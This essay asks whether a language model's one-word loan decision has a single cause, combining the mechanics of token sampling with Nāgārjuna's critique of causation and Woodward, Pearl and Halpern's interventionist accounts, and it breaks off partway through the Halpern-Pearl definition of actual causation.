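# Whether an AI model's output has a single cause or only a joint network of causes

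## What produces one answer from a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one word or piece of a word at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and companies also use them for routine judgments, such as sorting complaints or screening credit applications. Suppose a bank gives an assistant a loan application and asks for a single word, "approve" or "deny". The assistant answers "deny", and the applicant asks what caused that answer.

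Several things contributed to the model's answer. Training had fixed the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers, before the application arrived. The input consisted of the application and the bank's instructions. A random-number generator supplied a number that determined which word came out, and particular machines did the arithmetic while also serving other customers. People disagree about whether any one of these things can be the cause of the answer or only the whole network can.

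One position, which draws on the Buddhist philosopher Nāgārjuna, holds that asking who or what made the decision assumes a decision-maker with an essence, a nature it has independently of everything else, and that no such thing exists. A rival position holds that we can identify causes within the network by changing one factor and seeing what follows, and that this assumes no essence in anything. A third holds that the decision has an author, either the model or a character the model plays. All three have to fit how a language model arrives at a word, which is much less disputed.

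### From text to probabilities

The model receives more text than the applicant supplied. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how an assistant's operator places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before whatever the user writes. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long. In the bank's case, the system prompt might set out the lending rules and ask for a one-word verdict. The applicant may never see these instructions, but the model processes them and the application as one string.

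Software cuts this string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model combines those numbers with its weights through many layers of arithmetic. At the end stands one score for every token in the vocabulary, a measure of how well that token would continue the text. The scores (engineers call them logits) can be any real numbers, positive or negative. A function named softmax converts them into probabilities:

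P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which the operator sets. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1.

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words, "all", "the", "your" and "that", whose scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Changing the temperature changes these probabilities but not the scores. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, the four probabilities are between 0.23 and 0.27.

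For the loan assistant, suppose that "deny" and "approve" are the only tokens with any real chance. The formula then reduces to

P(deny) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_deny − u_approve) / τ))

so that only the gap between the two scores counts. If "deny" leads by 0.2 at a temperature of 1, its probability is about 0.55. The same small lead gives 0.60 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.88 at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "deny" approaches 1.

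Nothing random has happened up to this point. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in the copyright law article *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, emphasize that a trained model defines a fixed set of probabilities for each input, and that the variation users see comes from the way a separate procedure picks tokens from them. They add that the probabilities are fixed at the moment of use, but a developer can change the weights, and therefore the probabilities, by training the model further.

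### From probabilities to a word

The simplest way to pick a token is to take the most likely one every time. Jurafsky and Martin report that operators of large models mostly avoid this because the text comes out generic and repetitive. The usual method is to sample, which means choosing at random so that a token with probability 0.55 comes up 55 percent of the time. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Claude also calculates a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random. To avoid nonsense, it considers only the most likely words, those whose probabilities together reach a threshold of typically 0.99 or 0.999.

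*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) treats the choice of token as a fixed function of two inputs, the probabilities and a number between 0 and 1 drawn by a random-number generator. Given the probabilities, all the remaining randomness is in the draw, so the same probabilities and the same draw always give the same token. We can picture the function as a line of length 1 with the tokens laid end to end, each covering a stretch as long as its probability. In the four-word vocabulary, "all" would cover the line from 0 to 0.44 and "the" from 0.44 to 0.77, so a draw of 0.50 would give "the". For the loan assistant, "deny" covers the line from 0 to P(deny) and "approve" covers the rest, so the answer is "deny" whenever the draw is below P(deny).

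The chosen token is then added to the end of the text, and the whole computation runs again on the longer text to produce the next token. This repeats until a token marks the end of the answer. In Simmons's equations, each new token depends on all the input tokens, all the earlier output tokens, and its own fresh draw. A long answer thus takes as many draws as it has tokens, and an early draw can affect everything after it. If the bank had also asked for reasons, the model would have produced them as a continuation of a text that already contained the word "deny". Had the draw given "approve", the model would most likely have listed reasons to approve.

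Many current assistants generate a long stretch of working before they reach a verdict, so the verdict depends on many draws. The example uses a one-word answer so that it involves only one draw. This is more realistic than it may seem. Jurafsky and Martin show prompts that list the permitted answers and end at an opening bracket, which makes it very likely that the next token will be one of the options. Lemley and Cooper point out that services such as ChatGPT and Claude generally include other components that rework the prompt or filter the output, and these can also determine what a user sees. The example assumes that the bank's assistant has none, so the word on the loan officer's screen is the token that the draw selected.

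### Where the hardware and the server load enter

The steps so far assume exact numbers, but real machines store each number to a limited precision. The size of the rounding error depends on the chip, the software and the order in which the machine adds numbers. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware (Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs), and the models are so large that each one is spread over tens of chips or more. The company aims for answers of the same quality on all three, but in December 2024 it found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the likeliest token from consideration, even at a temperature of zero. This happened because some operations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, and they ranked different tokens highest, not because of anything in the model's weights.

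That was a fault, but small differences also arise when everything works as intended. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Adding the same numbers in a slightly different order during the computation could change the rounding enough to swap the two, and a system that always takes the most likely token would then continue with "butter". The paper distinguishes this variation, which persists at a temperature of zero, from sampling, which is randomness that someone chose to add and can switch off.

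Server load can affect an answer because providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. In an analysis quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab identifies varying load as the primary reason nearly all commercial services can return different results for the same request.

This makes it less obvious than it first seems what the "input" is. Joshi and colleagues ask whether the type of hardware, the software version and the other requests in the batch should count as part of it. If they do, then a server may well give the same output for the same input every time, even though a customer who sends the same prompt twice gets two answers. Either boundary is defensible. For asking about causes it is more useful to keep the word "input" for the text alone and to give the state of the machines a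 name of its own, the running conditions. The whole process then takes the form

output = f(weights, input, random draw, running conditions)

where f stands for the sequence of steps just described, from tokens to scores to probabilities to a word. The operator's choice of temperature and any cut-off for unlikely tokens belong to f and stay the same throughout. Given the same four values, f always returns the same output, because the randomness now sits in one of the four and not in the rule. Simmons has only the input tokens and the draws as outside variables, with the weights and the machinery tucked away inside the probabilities. That is enough for a study of how well a model can imitate a coin toss. Anyone who wants to know whether the weights or the hardware caused something has to bring them out as variables too.

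In practice, the four are not entirely separate. A computation produces the random number from a starting value called a seed. According to the documentation of FlashInfer, a library of sampling routines for language models, the number a request receives also depends on its row in the batch, even when the seed is the same. Other customers' traffic can therefore affect the draw as well as the probabilities. The formula still holds as long as "random draw" means the number the system actually used, however it was produced. The running conditions then cover the machines' effect on the probabilities.

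### The loan example in numbers

The example and its figures stay the same throughout, and the figures are invented to be easy to work with. The other input is the same application with a higher income, and the other weights are those of an earlier version of the model. The probability of "deny" for each combination of input and weights is as follows.

| Weights | Input | P(deny) |
|---|---|---|
| actual | actual | 0.55 |
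| actual | other | 0.20 |
| other | actual | 0.30 |
| other | other | 0.05 |

The actual draw is 0.50. With the actual weights and input, "deny" covers the line from 0 to 0.55, so the answer is "deny". The running conditions stay as they were on the day, so all four probabilities are the ones the bank's usual machines would compute.

A probability of 0.55 means that if the bank ran this application through the assistant a hundred times, with a fresh random draw each time, it could expect about 55 denials and 45 approvals. The bank ran it once, and the draw was 0.50. Because that was below the threshold of 0.55, the assistant produced the word "deny". How much of this result should be attributed to chance is disputed.

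### A factor's absence and a change in its value

People often confuse two questions about each of the four factors. The first is whether the model would have produced any answer without the factor. The second is whether the answer would have been different if the factor had had some other value.

Removing any one of the four factors leaves the system without an answer. Without the weights there are no scores. Without the input there is nothing to continue; in Simmons's model this case is undefined, and the system is "off". Without a draw, a system that works by sampling has probabilities but no way to select a word from them, and without machines nothing gets computed. At a temperature of zero no draw takes place, so there are only three factors. Since this is true of every answer such a system gives, approvals as well as denials, we cannot learn anything about this denial in particular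 by asking what would happen if a factor were absent.

An input, a draw or a set of weights can have an unusual value without being absent, and the process still runs. If the application form is blank, the model computes probabilities from the bank's instructions, which come with the form. A draw of 0 gives "deny" in the loan example. If every weight is zero, all the scores are equal, and softmax gives each token in the vocabulary the same small probability.

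Whether changing a factor's value would have changed the answer depends on the factor and on the new value. With everything else unchanged, the other input in the table would have produced "approve", and changing the draw from 0.50 to 0.60 would also have changed the answer, but changing it to 0.30 would have left the answer at "deny". The question is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the new value.

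A factor can be necessary for producing an output and still make no difference to what the output is. Lemley and Cooper describe an experiment in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B received a short passage from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and produced a nearly exact copy of the entire 304-page book. At each step, the next word of the original had by far the highest probability. The experiment used no random draws. If the researchers had sampled instead, each step would have needed a draw, but almost any number between 0 and 1 would have given the same word. In the loan assistant's case, by contrast, the probability was so close to 0.5 that a different draw, application wording or model version could each have changed the answer.

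## The argument that no single thing made the decision

The applicant who asks what caused the denial probably has a few candidates in mind, such as the model, the bank's instructions or bad luck. One response is that the question is mistaken because it assumes something could have made the decision alone. This argument is about eighteen centuries old, and its modern version is easier to judge alongside the original.

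### Nāgārjuna and his opponents

Nāgārjuna was a Buddhist monk who lived between 150 and 250 CE, probably in southern India. Almost nothing else about his life is certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nāgārjuna*, scholars agree that he is the most important Buddhist philosopher after the Buddha. His main work, the *Mūlamadhyamakakārikā*, has about 450 verses and is the central text of Madhyamaka, the "middle way" school.

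Nāgārjuna rejects svabhāva, which translators render as "essence", "substance" or "intrinsic nature". He denies that anything has its nature independently of other things and of the minds that sort the world into things. The English word "essence" can mislead, because he accepts essences in another sense. Heat is the essence of fire in that a fire that stopped being hot would no longer be a fire, and we could likewise say that a model with other weights would be a different model. Emptiness is the absence of svabhāva, and his school insisted that it does not mean that nothing exists.

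Nāgārjuna's main opponents included other Buddhists, the scholars of the Abhidharma schools. They held that everyday objects have no essence. They saw a chariot as a collection of parts that people find useful to group under one name. But they thought this analysis must stop at simple elements called dharmas, which have their natures by themselves. Nāgārjuna argued that it never stops. An Abhidharma scholar would have agreed with him that the bank's assistant is only a collection with a convenient name. They would have disagreed about whether anything in that collection has a nature by itself.

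*The Paradox of Causality in Mādhyamika* (Loy 1985) argues that belief in essences of this sort is a habit and does not depend on any theory. People may therefore have the habit even if they would deny that anything, least of all a computer program, has an essence. We accept that things change, yet we also treat them as staying the same and as separate from one another until something acts on them. Loy can agree in a seminar that everything depends on conditions and then, at lunch, take a colleague to be the same person as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the habit to an optical illusion in which two equal lines still look unequal after we have measured them. On this view, someone who knows exactly how a model turns scores into probabilities may still ask "Why did it turn me down?" as if "it" referred to one fixed thing.

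Nāgārjuna usually argues by supposing, as his opponent does, that a thing has an essence, and then showing that something absurd follows. He takes the cases one at a time, starting with causation, rather than giving a single argument meant to refute every belief in essences.

### The four ways a thing could arise

Nāgārjuna's first chapter opens with the claim that nothing has ever arisen, "Not from itself, not from another, not from both, nor without cause", as translated by Mark Siderits and Shōryū Katsura in *Nāgārjuna's Middle Way* (Wisdom Publications). In their commentary, Siderits and Katsura point out that classical Indian philosophers usually took causation to relate things, as when a seed in warm, moist soil causes a sprout, whereas modern science takes it to relate events. Nāgārjuna takes his four options to be exhaustive, so anyone who believes that things with essences arise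 has to accept one of them.

The ancient commentators argue that a thing cannot arise from itself, because it would already be present in its cause and its arising would be pointless. If heat were already in the fuel, people could warm their hands on unlit wood and would have no reason to light it. The effect also cannot be found in its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of petrol, oxygen and a spark, which contain no explosion even if a full enough description of them would let us predict one. Similarly, anyone who knew the loan assistant's weights, input, draw and running conditions could predict that it would answer "deny", but none of the four contains a denial.

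The Abhidharma scholars held the common-sense view that a thing arises from something else. Nāgārjuna objects that "something else" has to mean a thing with its own independent nature. An effect depends on its cause to exist, and a cause depends on its effect at least to be a cause, since nothing counts as a cause until it has an effect, so neither is independent. If they were independent, nothing would connect this effect to this cause in particular. The later commentator Bhāviveka argues that if cloth were wholly distinct from the threads it comes from, it would be no more closely related to them than curd is, and we should expect to get curd from threads as well.

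Nāgārjuna adds an argument about time. Before a person sees an object, the eyes, the light and the object have not yet produced any seeing, so it is unclear what makes them conditions of it. Once the person sees the object, these conditions have nothing left to produce. A chariot goes through an intermediate period in which it is half built, but a dharma is a simple element with no parts, so it either exists or does not. The Wisdom Publications commentary concludes that we read the relation of production into a regular sequence of events. This argument works best against people who believe in simple elements. An answer that a model builds token by token is much more like the chariot because it can be half finished, but to say so, Nāgārjuna's opponents would have to admit that "the answer" is a useful fiction.

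If a thing arises both from itself and from something else, the problems with each option still apply. The most plausible example is a statue that exists as a possibility in a block of marble until a sculptor makes it real. The block, the sculptor's work and the statue have their roles only in relation to one another, so even if this is a fair description of sculpture, it doesn't support the view that they have essences.

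The remaining option, that things arise without any cause, conflicts with the order we observe. Bhāviveka objects that anything could then come from anything at any time. Bocking (1984) translates a Chinese version of the work, with an early Indian commentary, in *An Annotated Translation of the Chung-lun*. The commentary gives a moral version of the objection, arguing that without causes, giving alms could send a person to hell and terrible crimes could lead to heaven.

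The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Nāgārjuna as arguing that the four options fail because they share a false assumption, that causes and effects are independent of each other and of the people who think about them. On this reading, his argument doesn't show that causation is impossible. The spark and the petrol, for example, exist whether or not anything explodes, but we group them as "the causes of the explosion" only because we want to explain it. Philosophers still dispute whether a thing that has causes must lack an essence. The Abhidharma scholars thought that a thing could have both.

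### The doer and the deed

A later chapter, on the relation between someone who acts and the action, comes closer to the applicant's question. It begins with an opponent who says that doers, deeds and doing plainly exist. The opponent has good reason to insist on this, because Buddhist ethics says that people experience the results of what they have done.

Nāgārjuna argues that a doer with an essence, or a "fixed" doer in Bocking's translation, would already be a doer whatever it did, so no deed could add anything to it. A fixed deed would already exist, leaving nothing for a doer to do. If both were fixed, each would exist without the other, and neither would have a cause. There would then be no merit, no wrongdoing and no consequences of either, which are the things the opponent wanted to protect. Making the doer or the deed unreal doesn't help, because an unreal doer can't do anything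 and no one can do an unreal deed.

The opponent then accuses Nāgārjuna himself of abolishing causes. Nāgārjuna replies that there is a doer because there is a deed, and a deed because there is a doer, and that this is all there is to establish. The commentary adds that people may go on speaking of doers and deeds in the ordinary way, although in the highest sense neither exists. Loy finds the same pattern in Nāgārjuna's chapter on motion, which argues against our idea of a mover that exists first and then moves. If it is already a mover, its motion occurs twice, and if it is not, we have to explain how a non-mover can move.

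According to this argument, the bank's assistant became a decision-maker at the same time as its output became a decision, and both depended on the practice of lending. Before the application arrived, there was only a file of weights on a disk. Nothing in the file itself made it a decider of loans, and the same file could have been used to write a poem. The word "deny" is also an ordinary token, which counts as a decision only because the bank uses the assistant to decide.

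This argument leaves room for an ordinary kind of decision-maker. It excludes something like the self that the Buddha rejected, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as unchanging, separate from the body and from every mental state, and the agent behind a person's decisions. Nobody would find anything that fits this description in the weights, the input, the random draw or the machines.

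### The argument applied to AI

Cyber Dharma's *Mūlamadhyamakakārikā* applies Nāgārjuna's work to AI systems chapter by chapter. It is part of an online series by Ruohang Feng, a software developer who founded the database project Pigsty and writes under the name Vonng. Feng writes in *Cyber Dharma* that he spent six months developing AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, and kept encountering problems that religious traditions had already analyzed. He claims that religious and engineering concepts have precisely the same structure. The argument about decisions relies only on Nāgārjuna's reasoning and some facts about how models work, not on this stronger claim.

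Feng asks "Where did this answer come from?" and considers four possibilities. The answer cannot have produced itself, because it did not exist before the model generated it. The weights cannot have produced it either, because they are a static table of numbers that does nothing until hardware runs it on some input with a random seed. If the model, the input, the hardware, the random-number generator and the temperature produced it together, Feng argues, no one can separate the cause from the conditions, because "The whole system is one indecomposable network". And if nothing produced the answer, it would be hard to explain why the same input gives roughly the same output each time.

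Feng concludes that the answer arose dependently and that no single entity made it. He advises engineers to stop asking who made a decision, because the question presupposes a decision-maker with an essence, and to ask instead which conditions jointly produced the decision and which of them, if altered, would change it. He considers attributing a decision to any particular thing a convention, not a fact.

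Feng draws a lesson for interpretability research, which tries to find out which input words, internal components or training examples led a model to an output. He objects that the whole network produces a decision in response to an input, and that no single neuron (one of the model's small internal units) is responsible for it. He concludes that researchers should map the web of dependencies and give up looking for the cause. He still sees a use for their present methods, whose results he describes as "useful conventions, not discovered facts". Good research, in his view, can aim to predict what a model will do, control it through changes that have reliable effects, and provide explanations that people can use.

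Feng returns to the subject when he discusses Nāgārjuna's chapter on cause and effect, where he asks whether a response is already present in the user's query. He says it cannot be, since sampling gives different responses to the same query. This reason would not apply to a system running at a temperature of zero on stable machines, which returns the same answer every time. But his conclusion still holds, because a model with different weights could answer the same query differently.

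Following Nāgārjuna, he also denies that emptiness is nihilism. In a chapter on the four noble truths, the core teachings of Buddhism, Nāgārjuna argues that things can work only because they are empty, since a thing with a fixed and independent nature could never change. Feng's example is that training can adjust a model's weights because no weight has its value by nature. In Cyber Dharma's *Cyber Heart Sutra*, another part of the series, he compares emptiness to the state of a running computer program. The program runs even though everything it does depends on its operating system, hardware and input.

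Feng's version departs from Nāgārjuna's in two places. First, Nāgārjuna's commentators reject arising "from both" because it combines two views that have already failed, whereas Feng rejects it because the factors are too entangled to tell cause from condition. That is a new claim and needs its own support. Second, Feng covers the chapter on doer and deed only in a row of a summary table, where he replaces "the model decides" with a decision that appears without any subject who decides. But Nāgārjuna treats doer and deed alike. If we reject the decision-maker because it depends on the decision, we must reject the decision too, and if we may keep the decision as a convention, we may also keep the decision-maker as one.

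The Immanent Frame's *For all intents and purposes (the ecology)* (2025) also looks at language models through Buddhist philosophy. It draws on Yogācāra, another Buddhist school, which offers a detailed causal analysis of how the inner and outer worlds are entangled. The piece argues that language models and our dealings with them reproduce deep-rooted presumptions about the world and ourselves, but can also reveal how closely things are related. This thesis concerns the place of language models in society and could be true whatever caused the word "deny" in a particular case, so it neither supports nor weakens Feng's advice to stop asking who decided.

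### The argument step by step

We can set out Feng's argument, with Nāgārjuna's reasoning filled in, as eight numbered statements:

1. To ask who or what made a decision is to assume a decision-maker with an essence, something that had the power to make the decision by itself.
2. The weights, the input, the random draw and the running conditions each contribute to the answer only in combination with the others.
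3. Nothing that contributes only in combination with other things has the power to make the decision by itself.
4. Therefore none of these factors is a decision-maker with an essence (from 2 and 3).
5. Therefore the question of who or what made the decision rests on a false assumption (from 1 and 4).
6. The factors form a single network that nobody can take apart into a cause and its background conditions.
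7. Therefore a statement that assigns the decision to one factor follows a convention and does not report a fact (from 5 and 6).
8. Therefore people who study models should map dependencies and stop looking for the cause (from 7).

One objection is that the whole system made the decision, since the whole does not need to combine with anything else. Nāgārjuna's followers can reasonably reply that a whole depends on its parts, as the chariot does, and that which parts belong to it depends on what someone wants to explain, so the system is not a unit that exists apart from such choices. The bank might count the assistant and its instructions as the system, while an engineer would add the server and the other customers' requests.

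The steps up to statement 4 are hard to fault. A system that works by sampling gives no answer if any of its four factors is missing, as statement 2 requires, and statement 3 is close to a definition. The problems are in statements 1 and 6. Statement 1 is about what people mean when they ask who decided, so no fact about language models can establish it. Nāgārjuna allows ordinary talk of doers, which suggests that people can ask who decided without assuming an essence, though that is a separate dispute. Statement 6 does not follow from the earlier statements, because factors can depend on one another for a result and still be distinguishable, as flour and an oven are in baking bread.

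### Four claims that come apart

Feng treats four conclusions as one: that there is no decision-maker with an essence, that attribution is conventional, that the network is indivisible, and that no part of it can be singled out. A person can accept some and reject others.

The claim that there is no decision-maker with an essence has the best support and is the easiest to accept. It rules out a thing that decides without help from anything else. An engineer who blames the system prompt for a bad answer probably never believed that the prompt acted alone, because the engineer knows that it affected the answer through the weights and the machines.

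The claim that attribution is conventional may mean only that people's interests affect which factor they call "the cause". This is plausible, since the applicant may care about the income figure while the bank's engineers care about the model version. Or it may mean that there are no facts about causation apart from the convention. That is much harder to believe, because the application with the higher income would have produced "approve" whatever anyone called the cause. Nāgārjuna's own framework fits the milder reading better, because it counts conventional truths as truths. In the Cyber Dharma volume on the Heart Sutra, Feng likewise treats ordinary statements that programs and agents exist as perfectly valid for engineering. He should be able to say the same of the statement that the income figure caused the denial.

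The network is indivisible in the sense that no part of it can produce an answer alone. The effect of changing one part may also depend on the state of the others. But we can change one factor and hold the rest fixed, as in the loan table, where the application changes and the weights stay the same. Feng's main example in Cyber Dharma is the common description of an agent as a language model plus memory plus tools. He argues that these boundaries are conventional, partly because the model learned to use tools from examples in its training data, so that ability is in its weights. He may be right, but an engineer can still disconnect a tool and watch the agent's behavior change.

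The advice to map dependencies is also in tension with the idea that the network is strictly indivisible, because a map needs separate points with lines between them. Loy argues that our idea of cause and effect requires distinct things, so if the things dissolve into their conditions, the relations between them dissolve too. He welcomes this result as a description of how an enlightened person experiences the world, but it would leave an engineer with neither causes nor dependencies. Feng wants to keep the dependencies, so he needs the parts to be distinct at least by convention.

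The claim that no part can be singled out is different in kind, because it is about how particular models work. Suppose the bank's instructions had contained the line "deny every application from this postcode", and the model obeyed it reliably. The line would have no essence, and its effect would depend on its author, the English language and the weights. Yet it would be easy to identify as the part that mattered for an applicant from that postcode. Something similar might or might not be true of a component inside the weights, and finding out requires experiments on real models rather than reasoning about essences.

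Feng's argument allows for such experiments. He recommends replacing "Who made this decision?" with questions such as "Which conditions, if changed, would change it?", and at the end of the essay he suggests that engineers keep asking this one about their own systems. For the loan decision, it has definite answers, such as the income figure and the version of the model. Feng would accept these answers and deny only that any of them is the real cause.

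## The argument that intervention can identify causes

Feng advises engineers to ask which conditions would change a decision if altered. Many philosophers and computer scientists think any such condition counts as a cause. On their view, the applicant could reasonably ask what caused the denial, and the bank can find out by changing one factor and seeing what the assistant returns.

The idea is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, forty years of intense discussion have cast doubt on every simple version of it, and the most popular refinement today uses systems of equations called causal models. This approach suits language models unusually well because the builders of a language model already know its equations.

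### Woodward's account of intervention

The philosopher James Woodward holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. X and Y are variables, which can take different values, such as the income on a form or the word the assistant returns. Not every way of changing X will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Low air pressure lowers the reading and also brings storms, so low readings go with storms but don't cause them. An experimenter who sets the needle by hand to match the air pressure will still find that low readings go with storms. A drug trial can also mislead if patients recover because they were given a pill and not because of what was in it.

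To exclude such cases, Woodward sets four conditions on an intervention on X:

1. The intervention alone fixes the value of X, so that X's usual causes no longer influence it.
2. The intervention does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention affects Y by such a route either.
4. The intervention leaves every other cause of Y as it was, except those that lie between X and Y.

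The drug trial breaks condition 2, and the experimenter who consults the air pressure breaks condition 3. For the loan, an engineer can meet all four conditions by changing only the income figure in the application and running it through the same weights with the same draw. An engineer who also added the words "valued customer" could not tell whether income affected the answer, since the added words could have changed it by themselves.

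Earlier theories of this kind defined a cause as something a free agent could use to bring about an effect. They had difficulty with earthquakes, because friction between continental plates causes them but nobody can move the plates. Woodward's conditions do not mention agents, and a natural event can meet them. Whether income affected the answer therefore does not depend on whether anyone runs the test or cares about the result.

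Critics say that the account is circular, because intervening on something means causing a change in it. Woodward accepts that he has not reduced causation to anything else, but replies that an engineer can know that the edit was a proper intervention without knowing whether income affects the answer. Otherwise, nobody could learn anything from an experiment. The account also conflicts with some philosophers' view that a cause must be linked to its effect by a physical process that carries energy or momentum. On that view, a gardener's failure to water a plant cannot strictly have caused its death, whereas Woodward's account allows that it did. By the same reasoning, the bank's failure to tell the assistant to refer borderline cases to a person would be a cause of the denial if such an instruction would have prevented it.

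### Pearl's causal models and three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the idea a mathematical form. His causal models consist of variables, the values each can take, and equations for how each depends on others. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) explains that the equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side sets the left-hand side but not the reverse. Factors outside the model set the values that the equations start from. Pearl represents an intervention, written do(X = x), by replacing the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaving the other equations unchanged.

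The procedure assumes that each equation represents a separate mechanism that can be changed without changing the others. Feng's claim that the network is "indecomposable" conflicts with this assumption only if it means that no mechanism can be changed separately. An engineer can make such a change to the loan assistant by loading the earlier version's weights and running the same application with the same draw.

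Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that a language model literally fits this description, because an input causes it to produce an output through mechanisms that equations can describe. If the running conditions are held fixed, the loan assistant needs only one equation, the rule that the answer is "deny" whenever the draw is below P(deny).

Pearl distinguishes three levels of question about such a system: association, intervention and counterfactual. The loan figures give a different number at each level.

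Association concerns which things occur together in the records. Suppose the bank had sent all applications with the lower income to the current version of the model and all those with the higher income to the earlier version, and the applications were otherwise like those in the example. The records would show denial rates of 55 percent for the lower income and 5 percent for the higher. A reader could easily conclude that the higher income lowers the risk of denial by 50 percentage points.

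An intervention would change the income and nothing else. With the current weights, P(deny | do(input = other)) is 0.20, so the higher income lowers the probability of denial by 35 percentage points. The other 15 points of the difference in the records came from the change of version.

A counterfactual is about what would have happened on this one occasion. If the bank logged the draw of 0.50, it knows that the assistant would have approved the loan with the higher income. If the bank kept no log, it knows only that the draw was below 0.55. The higher income would have reversed the decision for any draw from 0.20 up to 0.55, so the probability of a reversal is 0.35/0.55, or about 64 percent. Halpern and Hitchcock allow for this uncertainty by assigning probabilities to unobserved values. The bank may be unsure whether income was a cause on this occasion, even though it either was or wasn't.

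Data from a lower level do not generally settle questions at a higher one. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) calls this result the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. In the loan example, if a different sampling program always laid the likeliest token first along the line from 0 to 1, "approve" would cover everything from 0 to 0.80 with the higher income. The denial rates would still be 55 and 20 percent, but every applicant the assistant denied would have been approved with the higher income, instead of 64 percent of them. Nobody could distinguish the two programs by repeating trials with fresh draws. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, because nobody can treat the same patient twice on the same occasion, but an engineer who has the weights, the code and the recorded draw can run the occasion again with one change.

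None of this requires a view about what the factors are in themselves. In causal modeling, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, causes and effects are usually the values of variables. The definitions concern whether one value depends on another, not whether the income figure or the weights could exist alone. If anything, they suit things without a fixed nature. Woodward discusses a stricter version of his account on which something can be a cause only if we can make sense of its being otherwise. On this version, if we have no coherent idea of a thing that exists without being physical, being physical does not cause an object to stay below the speed of light. The weights can be causes on this version because they could have had other values. Whether a Buddhist philosopher can accept this is a separate dispute.

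### Three causes of one denial

The simplest test for a cause on a particular occasion is the but-for test, which courts use widely in injury cases. A factor is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and some other value of the factor would have prevented the outcome. The following table applies the test to the loan and includes two further draws that will matter later.

| Weights | Input | P(deny) | Draw 0.50 | Draw 0.15 | Draw 0.03 |
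|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| actual | actual | 0.55 | deny | deny | deny |
| actual | other | 0.20 | approve | deny | deny |
| other | actual | 0.30 | approve | deny | deny |
| other | other | 0.05 | approve | approve | deny |

The actual draw was 0.50, below the P(deny) of 0.55, so the model answered "deny". Changing only the input lowers P(deny) to 0.20, and changing only the weights lowers it to 0.30. Both values are below the draw, so either change gives "approve". Raising only the draw, to 0.70, also gives "approve", because the draw is then above P(deny). The input, the weights and the draw are therefore all but-for causes of the denial. The invented figures don't cover the running conditions, but the bank could test those in the same way by repeating the computation on other machines.

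This result holds even though the three factors worked only in combination. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a forest that burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. When both happen, each is a but-for cause, because the forest would not have burned without it.

However, the applicant wanted to know *the* cause, and the test identifies three without giving a reason to prefer any of them. Someone who reports only the income figure leaves out two other factors, and changing either would have changed the answer just as surely. The intervention argument therefore supports much of what Feng says about joint causes, and contradicts only his further claim that nobody can pick out a cause within the network.

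### When causes back each other up

Now suppose the draw was 0.15. P(deny) is 0.30 with the earlier weights and 0.20 with the higher income, so the answer is still "deny" after either change alone. With both changes, P(deny) falls to 0.05 and the answer becomes "approve". Under the but-for test, the draw is a cause, since a draw of 0.70 would have given "approve", but neither the weights nor the input is. That can't be right, because the weights and the input together made the difference between a denial and an approval.

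Chen (2024), in *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy*, gives a more everyday case. A person walks home in the rain and a passing car splashes them from head to toe. They would still have got wet without the rain, and also without the car, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. The usual repair is to look for dependence that the back-up cause hides. If we imagine that the car did not pass, the person would have stayed dry without the rain. Andreas and Guenther (2022) call accounts that do this "sophisticated".

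The repair needs limits, as another of Halpern's examples shows. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. If we may show that Suzy was a cause by imagining that Billy didn't throw, we may also imagine that Suzy didn't throw, and then Billy counts as a cause even though his rock played no part in breaking the bottle. A bank could face the same problem if it added a filter that turned every "approve" for this applicant into "deny". If the model returned "deny" by itself, the filter would have changed nothing, and we wouldn't want to blame it for the denial.

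Pearl offered three related definitions of what he called actual causation, as Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, recounts, the later ones with Joseph Halpern. Their 2001 version let in some false causes, so they tightened it in 2005, and Halpern replaced part of it in 2015. In all the versions that Halpern compares, a factor or group of factors X with the value x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

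- **AC1:** X had the value x, and the outcome occurred.
- **AC2:** The outcome depends on X in a sense that differs between versions.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions. Without this rule, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

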